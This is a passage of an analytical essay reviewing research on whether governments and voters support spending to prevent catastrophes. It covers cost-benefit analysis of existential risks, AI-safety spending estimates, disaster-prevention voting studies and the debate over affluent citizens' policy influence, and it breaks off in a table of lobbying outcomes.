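Shulman and Thornley wrote partly for longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be uniquely terrible because it would prevent enormous numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a government that fully accepted this argument would have to demand too much of people alive now. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a small risk, or build underground colonies whose residents would never leave. It would pay for these projects by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks.

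They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay to protect themselves. The programme they propose would cost about $120 per American per year.

This argument is persuasive about the underground colonies, but few longtermists ask governments for anything so extreme. A government could give some weight to future people and still limit the sacrifices it demands of people alive today. Democracies often adopt safety rules that cost more than they are worth, and nobody calls those rules undemocratic. Leaders also sometimes persuade voters to accept a burden for moral reasons. Voters will probably accept policies whose costs exceed their benefits by some margin, but even a policy they would readily accept can win no votes. Shulman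 and Thornley themselves say that politicians have little incentive to promote this kind of prevention.

Cost-benefit analysis leaves some room for moral concern. If people will pay for something because they think it is right, an analyst can count the amount they would pay as a benefit. The Justice Department did this when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild.

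People's views on extinction seem to respond to argument. In one survey, 23 per cent judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. However, people who give this answer in a survey may not be willing to pay higher taxes to prevent extinction.

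Shulman and Thornley expect their policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway and each project reduces risk by less once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then ruins humanity's future. The total existential risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak, removing half a percentage point of risk. If the government had already halved the chance that an outbreak ruins humanity's future, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

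The example shows why returns diminish, but not how fast. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the risk that would remain under either policy, and they say their graph comparing projects is not to scale. Their claim is most doubtful if much of the remaining danger can be reduced only through very expensive measures, such as delaying a technology that people want. Cost-benefit analysis might still support a delay if the danger were large enough, but a policy that put overwhelming weight on future generations would support one more readily.

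### Smaller countries

A smaller country would get much less benefit for the same cost. Britain has about 69 million people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million, or $2.6 million. If Britain paid the full $400 billion for the same 0.1-point cut, it would save about 38,000 British lives in expectation. Discounted at 7 per cent, those lives would be worth about $50 billion, an eighth of the cost. Even with a 0.5-point cut and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit would be about $370 billion, still less than the cost.

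Most of the benefit of a national programme to prevent catastrophes goes to people in other countries. Cutting 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, but fewer than 4 per cent of them are American. The United States is still rich and populous enough for the programme to be worthwhile. Few other countries are, and each would do better to let another country pay.

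Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost. Their example is a $1 trillion project that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. The economics is sound, but international agreements are hard to reach even when every party would gain. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent, though American analysts had found that the benefits to the United States of cutting these chemicals would exceed the costs even if it acted alone. Without such an agreement, governments that rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis will leave more of the risk in place than Shulman and Thornley suggest.

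### Fat tails

Shulman and Thornley could multiply a probability by a loss because they had a single figure for each. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper doubt about the method in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where he considered what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome might be.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each step adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total settles at about $111 billion. Now suppose the chances for the same losses fall more slowly, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Each step then adds another $100 billion, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians would say the second set of risks has a fat tail, because extreme outcomes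 remain fairly likely. An analyst who counted only the first three steps would report an expected loss of $300 billion, and one who counted six would report $600 billion.

Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people know too little. Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and they are unsure how far to trust the models they use to interpret that evidence. Averaging over these possibilities gives extreme warming a higher probability than a single well-understood model would. Standard economic formulas also assume that each lost dollar hurts more as people grow poorer, without any upper limit. Together, the fat tail and this assumption can make the expected loss infinite, a result economists call the Dismal Theorem.

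William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem depends on special conditions that do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. He objected in particular to the assumption that societies would pay unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of collapse, as Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* explains. Governments don't spend unlimited amounts to prevent asteroid strikes, and people who take dangerous jobs for higher pay put a finite price on a small risk of death. Nordhaus also expected societies to learn more about the climate in time to change course.

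He seems to be right about infinity. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the loss can be no greater than the death of every American. His point about learning is weaker for dangers that arrive quickly. A government can revise its climate policy as temperatures rise, but it may have only weeks to respond to an engineered virus.

Weitzman's more practical concern was that a finite answer can still be unreliable. Devanney, in *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, quotes him advising economists to admit that their estimates for such risks might be "arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on what they assume about the tail and where they cut it off. Devanney considers this a polite way of calling the results useless. Nordhaus was less dismissive and accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose their probabilities. Weitzman (2011) later argued, in *Fat-tailed uncertainty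 in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, that other mathematics would have led to similar conclusions. He found it peculiar that standard analyses of climate change hardly responded to extreme possibilities.

Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes may therefore be most useful for finding the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a policy. Officials may never know whether a programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points or 0.5, but they can ask whether the cut is likely to exceed the break-even figure of 0.06.

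### Several catastrophes at once

Analysts usually study one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this can lead to bad decisions when prevention is very expensive. Even if the benefit of preventing each of several catastrophes exceeds the cost, a society might do best by preventing only some of them.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless people prevent it. Consumption today is 1, so if both happen, future consumption is a quarter. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so losses hurt more as people get poorer. With no prevention, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

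People in this society would give up 40 per cent of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either catastrophe alone. They would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, because people who have already sacrificed a great deal feel each further sacrifice more sharply. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption, either project passes the ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, since 40 is more than 35. But preventing one raises welfare to −4.62, while preventing both raises it only to −4.73, so the society should prevent one and accept the other.

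Each catastrophe also makes preventing the other more valuable. People would pay 33 per cent of consumption to avoid a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40 per cent if there were a second, because the second would leave them poorer and less able to bear the first. When catastrophes kill people, a second one can instead make preventing the first less valuable, because a person saved from the first may soon die in the second.

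Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers, which they stressed were speculative. Preventing any one would be worth the cost if society did nothing about the other six. With moderate aversion to risk, the best plan was to prevent five and leave out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the best plan included preventing a climate catastrophe, which they treated as unlikely but very damaging, and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the others doesn't always find the best plan either. In another of their examples, a society should prevent two lesser catastrophes and leave the one that looks most worth preventing.

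These complications matter only when the total cost is large relative to the economy. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.13 per cent of American GDP a year, so the ordinary test should work well enough. It would work less well if a government wanted to spend 5 per cent of the country's income.

### How much to spend on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones recommends spending on that scale in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At the usual value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending up to about 5 per cent of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, though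 he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

Jones then builds a model in which AI might kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. In his main case the risk is 1 per cent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

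The main result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, reducing the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The model seems to include one year of the cost but the protection from all ten years of spending. If the full cost is included, even the first dollar is not worth spending in his main case. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a 1 per cent risk, a reduction worth $25,000.

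Large spending on AI safety could still be reasonable. Jones's 1 per cent is lower than many experts' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk were 5 per cent and the rest of his main case stayed the same, the first dollars spent would easily pay for themselves. They might also achieve more than he assumes, because AI safety research has received so little money.

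Jones has since summarized his conclusion as spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Over ten years, that would cost each American about $8,500. The spending would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk or a sixtieth of a 5 per cent risk. Shulman and Thornley, by contrast, budgeted at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a whole decade. They costed particular kinds of work that a government could fund now, whereas Jones assumed that more money would always buy at least some more safety. Nobody has shown how researchers could usefully spend $310 billion a year.

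In his model, Jones also assumes that companies will build advanced AI, and examines only how much to spend on making it safer. In a 2024 paper he considered whether to accept the risk at all, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also greatly reduced deaths from other causes. Because companies bear only a small part of the danger they create, Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

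### Why agencies rarely do the analysis

The law professor Michael Livermore argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that many steps against catastrophic risk would already pass the tests the American government uses, but that nobody has to carry out those tests. He therefore thinks better methods would not solve the main problem.

Cost-benefit analysis usually starts when an agency wants to issue a rule. The agency estimates the rule's effects and sends its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that may ask for changes. A court may later examine the reasoning. If the agency never proposes a rule, none of this happens. The law lets courts order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but Livermore says unreasonable delay is so hard to prove that the provision has almost no practical effect.

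This arrangement would work if agencies always tried to regulate too much, because OIRA would then only need to stop the bad rules. Some economists have argued that agencies do, because officials want bigger budgets and wider powers. Livermore finds this theory too simple. A bigger budget doesn't raise an official's salary, and a court can throw out a rule that took years of work, so many officials find it easier to do nothing.

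Livermore expects this inertia to affect catastrophic risks more than most. Often no agency is clearly responsible for them. During COVID-19, many American agencies had overlapping duties, but for advanced AI and bioengineering he could not identify even an obvious lead agency. Most of the people at risk are foreigners or have not been born, so they cannot vote in American elections. Officials and voters also find tiny probabilities hard to think about, and may prefer not to dwell on disasters that frighten them.

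OIRA has occasionally asked agencies to consider new actions. Under George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public "prompt letters". One urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats, and another asked the workplace safety agency to look into requiring defibrillators. Under Barack Obama, agencies had to search their existing rules for ones to change or repeal. They found several hundred possible reforms, which were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that agencies might have made better use of the time.

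Livermore wants a president to order a similar search for neglected catastrophic risks. OIRA would lead it with other agencies, invite public comment, and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses. It could recommend research or new laws as well as regulations. He warns that the office is already overstretched and would need more staff.

The assessment of global catastrophic risk that Congress ordered later in 2022 helps somewhat, but a report every ten years will rarely affect what an agency does next. Most of Shulman and Thornley's programme would also fall outside OIRA's usual work, because it consists of public spending, and the presidential orders on cost-benefit analysis cover regulations. Congress would still have to approve the spending, however favourable the cost-benefit analysis was.

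## Whether voters reward prevention

Many political scientists doubt that prevention wins votes for members of Congress. *Lesson‐Drawing from New Zealand and Covid‐19*, an article on pandemic planning, describes prevention as arguably "a mug's game for any government". When a levee holds, nobody can see how bad the flood would have been without it, but a family whose house has flooded knows what a relief cheque is worth and who was in office when it came. Prevention also costs money now, while the benefit may arrive under a later government.

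### Relief and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the argument on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Prevention spending, which they call preparedness, included flood control, earthquake planning and training for firefighters.

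Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time, after removing the national swing in each election. They also controlled for disaster damage and for how well the president's party had done in the county at the previous election. The previous result matters because presidents seem to favour their supporters. A county received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party.

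Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimate for prevention spending was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and fairly precise. At the top of its 95 per cent range, raising prevention spending from $1 to $2 per person would gain the party about 0.03 points, compared with about 0.18 for the same increase in relief.

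Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention. Prevention spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents by 2004, even counting new grants to fire departments that had more to do with terrorism.

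Voters may reward payments to individuals more than disaster relief in general. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes for the president's party only when it was paid to individuals. Grants to states and towns for work such as clearing debris brought the party no detectable gain. These results suggest a narrower conclusion than the one the researchers drew, which was that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether prevention money paid to individuals would also win votes, because only 0.4 per cent of prevention money was paid that way.

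Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for why voters did not reward prevention. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the explanation that voters have short memories. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not find out whether voters had heard about the prevention.

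### Fifteen dollars for one

The lack of reward matters only if prevention works. To test whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with prevention spending there over the previous two election periods. They estimated that a 1 per cent increase in prevention spending reduced damage in the next period by 0.105 per cent.

Damage avoided: 0.105 per cent × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

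Extra spending: 1 per cent × $670 million = $6.7 million

Damage avoided per dollar: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

This covers only one four-year period, but a levee keeps working for longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed it loses 6 per cent of its value a year to wear, and they discounted future benefits at 4 per cent a year. Together, wear and discounting divide the benefit by about 1.47 every four years. A dollar of prevention therefore saves $5.00 in the first period, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of about $15.

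The $15 estimate is very uncertain, since the standard error on the 0.105 figure gives a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects that governments chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project funded would probably save less. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. The case for spending more doesn't depend on the exact figure, because prevention would still be a good investment at $3.

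### What people say they want

Healy and Malhotra studied votes, while Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed people's opinions for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They recruited people through a survey company, weighted the answers to match the population, and registered their main hypotheses in advance.

In 2021, 69 per cent of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Support for more spending was also slightly higher for prevention than for relief, even though respondents were warned that spending much more might require a tax increase. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government put prevention first. In 2023, with the pandemic less prominent, the share putting prevention first was only about 5 points lower.

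People often give sensible-sounding survey answers without having thought much about the subject. To check for this, Gilens and colleagues asked people what came to mind about disaster spending before the survey mentioned prevention. About 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief. Everyone later read nine arguments for prevention and ten for relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 80 among people who had so far read only the arguments for it, and 72 among those who had read both sides. Agreement with putting relief first fell similarly, from 61 to 55.

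The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra came from an experiment about an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Respondents considered a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and one who had not. They then considered the same choice for relief. Spending more on prevention raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Across all the answers, prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as relief did.

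Another survey found less enthusiasm for preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median share for preparedness was 48 per cent. They stress that this is significantly below half and write of mass opposition to preparedness, though Gilens and colleagues see the same figure as evidence of mass support.

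The comparison with actual spending favours Gilens and colleagues. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3 per cent of the total. The median respondent wanted it to receive 48 per cent. However, people with no firm view may simply split a budget evenly, which would give a similar figure.

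Bechtel and Mannino also told some people that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those people gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who weren't told this, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

### Disaster prevention on the ballot

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures on preventing natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved nine of the 11, or 82 per cent. Voters approved 75 per cent of the 1,895 measures on all subjects that legislatures put to them at general elections between 1990 and 2016.

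Disaster prevention was therefore about as popular as other measures legislatures put on the ballot, though there were so few cases that one more defeat would have put it below the average. Legislatures also choose what to propose and when. California's Proposition 1E, which authorized about $4 billion of borrowing for levees and flood control, passed with 64 per cent of the vote in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra treat it as an example of how a disaster elsewhere can briefly make people care about prevention.

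Most of the measures relied on borrowing or budget reserves, which are easier for voters to accept than higher taxes. The only one listed as raising a tax, California's Proposition 30 in 2022, failed with 43 per cent of the vote. It would have taxed incomes above $2 million to pay for zero-emission vehicles as well as wildfire prevention, so voters may have had other reasons to reject it.

### Preferring prevention and rewarding it

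People can want prevention and still not vote for the politicians who provide it. To reward a politician for a new levee, voters have to know about the levee, know who paid for it, and care enough to let it affect their vote. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had done, but the voters in Healy and Malhotra's data had to find out for themselves. There was little for them to notice, since federal prevention spending in the three years before the 2000 election came to $1.59 per person, excluding grants to fire departments.

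Suppose a prevention project would gain the president's party one percentage point in a county if every voter knew about it, but only one in fifty does. The gain would then be 0.02 points, which is small enough to fit Healy and Malhotra's results. Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters can see exactly what they would be paying for and don't have to give a politician credit.

Project Impact offers a little evidence that voters are more likely to reward prevention when it is publicised. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could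 not rule out that other differences between the counties explained it.

Even well-informed voters might care too little about prevention to change their votes. The survey's imaginary governor had no record on crime, schools or abortion, and respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about disasters. In a real election, prevention competes with other issues, and people whose homes have flooded are likely to care more about relief than the average voter cares about levees. None of these researchers told real voters about real prevention spending and then measured how they voted, so their studies can't show whether voters fail to reward prevention because they don't know about it or because they don't care enough.

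Party loyalty may also limit the credit a president can earn. In a July 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63 per cent of Republicans were confident that the federal government was prepared for disasters, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats.

Short has nevertheless told officials they are wrong to assume voters won't reward spending on prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). His surveys give officials good reason to think voters would approve of this spending, but they don't show that approval will turn into votes, and it didn't in the elections Healy and Malhotra studied.

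### What politicians think voters want

Some politicians seem to underestimate public support for preparedness. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. They found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's brief on the study. The legislators also said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

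A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicize it, so voters don't hear about it and give no credit. Politicians' beliefs may therefore partly explain Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on prevention. Still, a legislator who misjudges what people want can be right about what wins elections, and anyone who had read Healy and Malhotra would have good reason to concentrate on relief.

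News coverage might persuade some officials to support prevention. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that needed a substantial tax increase. Gilens and colleagues also suggest that officials respond more to small, vocal groups than to the public as a whole. Disaster victims asking for help are such a group, but people usually don't know in advance that a levee will save them.

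### Blame after a disaster

Voters who never reward prevention could still encourage it by punishing governments when disasters happen. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?* cites research that found American voters punished the president's party for tornado damage. It also cites a study of 156 countries over 35 years, which found that disasters made governments more likely to lose office. A politician who expects blame for any flood has a reason to build levees, even if voters know nothing about them.

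Healy and Malhotra found no clear evidence that voters punish incumbents for disaster damage, although the estimated penalty roughly doubled when they counted only damage from the year before the election. Relief doesn't always make up for a government's failure. After Hurricane Katrina, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, though the Iraq war and the financial crisis hurt them too.

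The threat of blame gives politicians little incentive to prevent rare disasters. If a disaster strikes on average once a century, the chance that it falls within a particular four-year term is about 4 per cent, so a president who neglects the risk will usually escape the consequences. A severe enough disaster might also prevent any later election in which voters could hold someone responsible.

### Disasters with no precedent

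The evidence on voters comes mostly from hazards that Americans know well. In Healy and Malhotra's records, counties had at least one event causing $50,000 or more of damage before an election 95 per cent of the time. Voters have no such experience of an engineered pandemic that kills most of the world's population.

Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can increase support for preparedness without the need for difficult predictions about the future. Advocates of preventing an unprecedented disaster have no such losses to cite, so they must rely on predictions. Even after a real disaster, interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, although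 the change in the question probably explains some of the fall.

More encouragingly, people don't seem to need personal experience of a disaster to support preparing for one. Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent link between experience and support, whether they measured experience by people's own accounts or by county records of injuries and damage. But people who have never been flooded still know that floods happen, and it is harder to accept that something entirely new could happen.

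Relief would hardly be possible after the worst catastrophes, so preventing them would compete with lower taxes and other public services rather than with relief. Gilens and colleagues asked people to consider those costs but never named an amount. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $120 per American per year, well over a hundred times what the federal government spent on disaster prevention around 2000. People who would happily pay for better levees might not agree to pay that much.

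Gilens and colleagues also asked only about spending. Some preventive measures, such as a ban on making mirror bacteria, would cost taxpayers little but would stop scientists or companies from doing something they want to do. Support for flood control is very weak evidence about whether voters would accept such restrictions or reward the politicians who imposed them.

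## Who influences government policy

Officials might adopt preventive policies that win them no votes if someone other than voters persuaded them to. Political scientists have tried to measure how much influence citizens, affluent people, lobbyists and researchers have on American policy. Their best-known finding is that ordinary citizens have almost no influence, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

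### Citizens and the affluent

Martin Gilens, who later co-wrote the surveys on disaster prevention, spent years collecting national polls in which Americans said whether they favoured a proposed policy change. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), he and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 of these questions from 1981 to 2002. For each question, they estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income distribution and those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

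Their model had roughly this form:

chance of adoption = α + β₁ × (middle-income support) + β₂ × (affluent support) + β₃ × (interest group support)

Each β measures how closely policy adoption follows one group's wishes when the other groups' wishes stay the same. On its own, middle-income support predicted adoption fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Some journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

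The word "independent" matters because the two income groups usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6 per cent of them. Of the 185 proposals on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 (53 per cent) and the middle on 87 (47 per cent), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

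When middle-income people got their way over the affluent, it was mostly by blocking a change. The government made 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26 per cent of those that only middle-income people favoured. The affluent also seemed to have more influence when both groups favoured a proposal, since it was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the affluent were the keener group. Branham and colleagues conclude that the affluent have somewhat more influence than they should, but do not dominate.

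In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argued that middle-income people could be well represented even if officials ignored them and followed the affluent. Where the two groups' support for proposals differed by more than 10 percentage points, the proposals that middle-income people liked best still tended to be the ones the affluent liked best. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have if officials had followed middle-income people instead.

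Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that agreeing with a policy is different from influencing it. He also thought the coincidence too weak to satisfy middle-income Americans, because the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. Closing the gap would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

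Gilens's distinction between influencing policy and getting one's way only by agreeing with the affluent matters a good deal for prevention. If the general public came to want protection against engineered pandemics and the affluent did not, the public would get some protection only if it had real influence.

Researchers also disagreed about whether any model could tell two such similar groups apart. One critic simulated data in which average citizens had a substantial effect, with a coefficient of 0.41, and reported that Gilens and Page's method would find almost no effect more than 20 per cent of the time. But the critic had kept only the roughly 5 per cent of simulated datasets in which citizens' influence happened to look weak. When Gilens reran the simulation without that filter and one other faulty step, the figure fell below 1 per cent.

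### Simpson's paradox

In May 2026, Enns raised a more serious challenge in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), which re-examined the work that had made Gilens's finding famous before he and Page built their model. To separate the income groups, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Across the 723 such proposals for the poorest tenth and the affluent, the coefficient was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent.

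Enns traces this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of cases disappears or reverses in the combined set. This table illustrates the paradox with invented figures for 400 proposals, 100 in each row.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40 of 100 |
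| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 60 of 100 |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20 of 100 |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40 of 100 |

Among the proposals that the affluent like more, an increase in support among the poor from 30 to 50 per cent goes with 20 more adoptions. Among those that the poor like more, an increase from 50 to 70 per cent also goes with 20 more. But when all 400 proposals are combined, the government adopts 40 per cent of them whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour (at 50 per cent, it adopts 80 out of 200). In the combined figures the poor seem to have no influence at all, while adoption still climbs from 20 to 60 per cent as support among the affluent rises.

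The real data have the same structure. When Enns accounted for which group liked each proposal more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. When he simulated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had the same influence (0.164 each), Gilens's method typically gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

This does not prove that the groups have equal influence. In the invented table, the adoption rate is always 10 points below affluent support, so officials who cared only about the affluent would produce these figures. So would officials who averaged the two groups' support, if some other obstacle lowered the adoption rate by 20 points for every proposal that the poor liked more. Enns found the same difficulty in his simulations, where his corrected method gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31 even when only the affluent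 had influence. He concludes that nobody can tell from Gilens's data which income group the government follows.

Gilens and Page's 2014 model used all the proposals, so it does not have this flaw. But Enns shows that the model's results depend heavily on how much of the similarity between the groups' answers comes from errors in the polls, and nobody knows how much does.

In the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the correction changes the political conclusion much, since proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are still more likely to become law. Enns answered that this is hardly an advantage when most affluent people oppose the proposal. In 1986, for example, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor wanted to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health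 insurance programme for older people. His answer shows that the affluent don't always benefit from the pattern, but of two proposals equally popular with the affluent, the one that more poor people want still tends to have less chance of becoming law.

Enns has stronger evidence about the public as a whole, whose views are almost unrelated to those of business groups. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, too close for him to say which mattered more. This is only a correlation, but a field experiment supports the idea that legislators respond to public opinion when they know about it. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than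 the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

None of this measures the influence of the very rich. Enns points out that an income at the 90th percentile was about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Billionaires and companies that spend heavily on AI lobbying are a different group. Pollsters also mostly ask about proposals already under discussion, so their data can't show who keeps an issue from being discussed. That omission may matter more for unfamiliar catastrophes than for taxes or Medicare.

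### What lobbying achieves

In 1999 telecommunications companies began a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax on phone service. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer organizations, backed it, and nobody organized against it. The campaign still failed, partly because the economy weakened and Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's own plans.

The campaign is one of 98 cases in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The study is unusual because the researchers asked lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, instead of choosing famous fights. More active organizations were more likely to be in the sample. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

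| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

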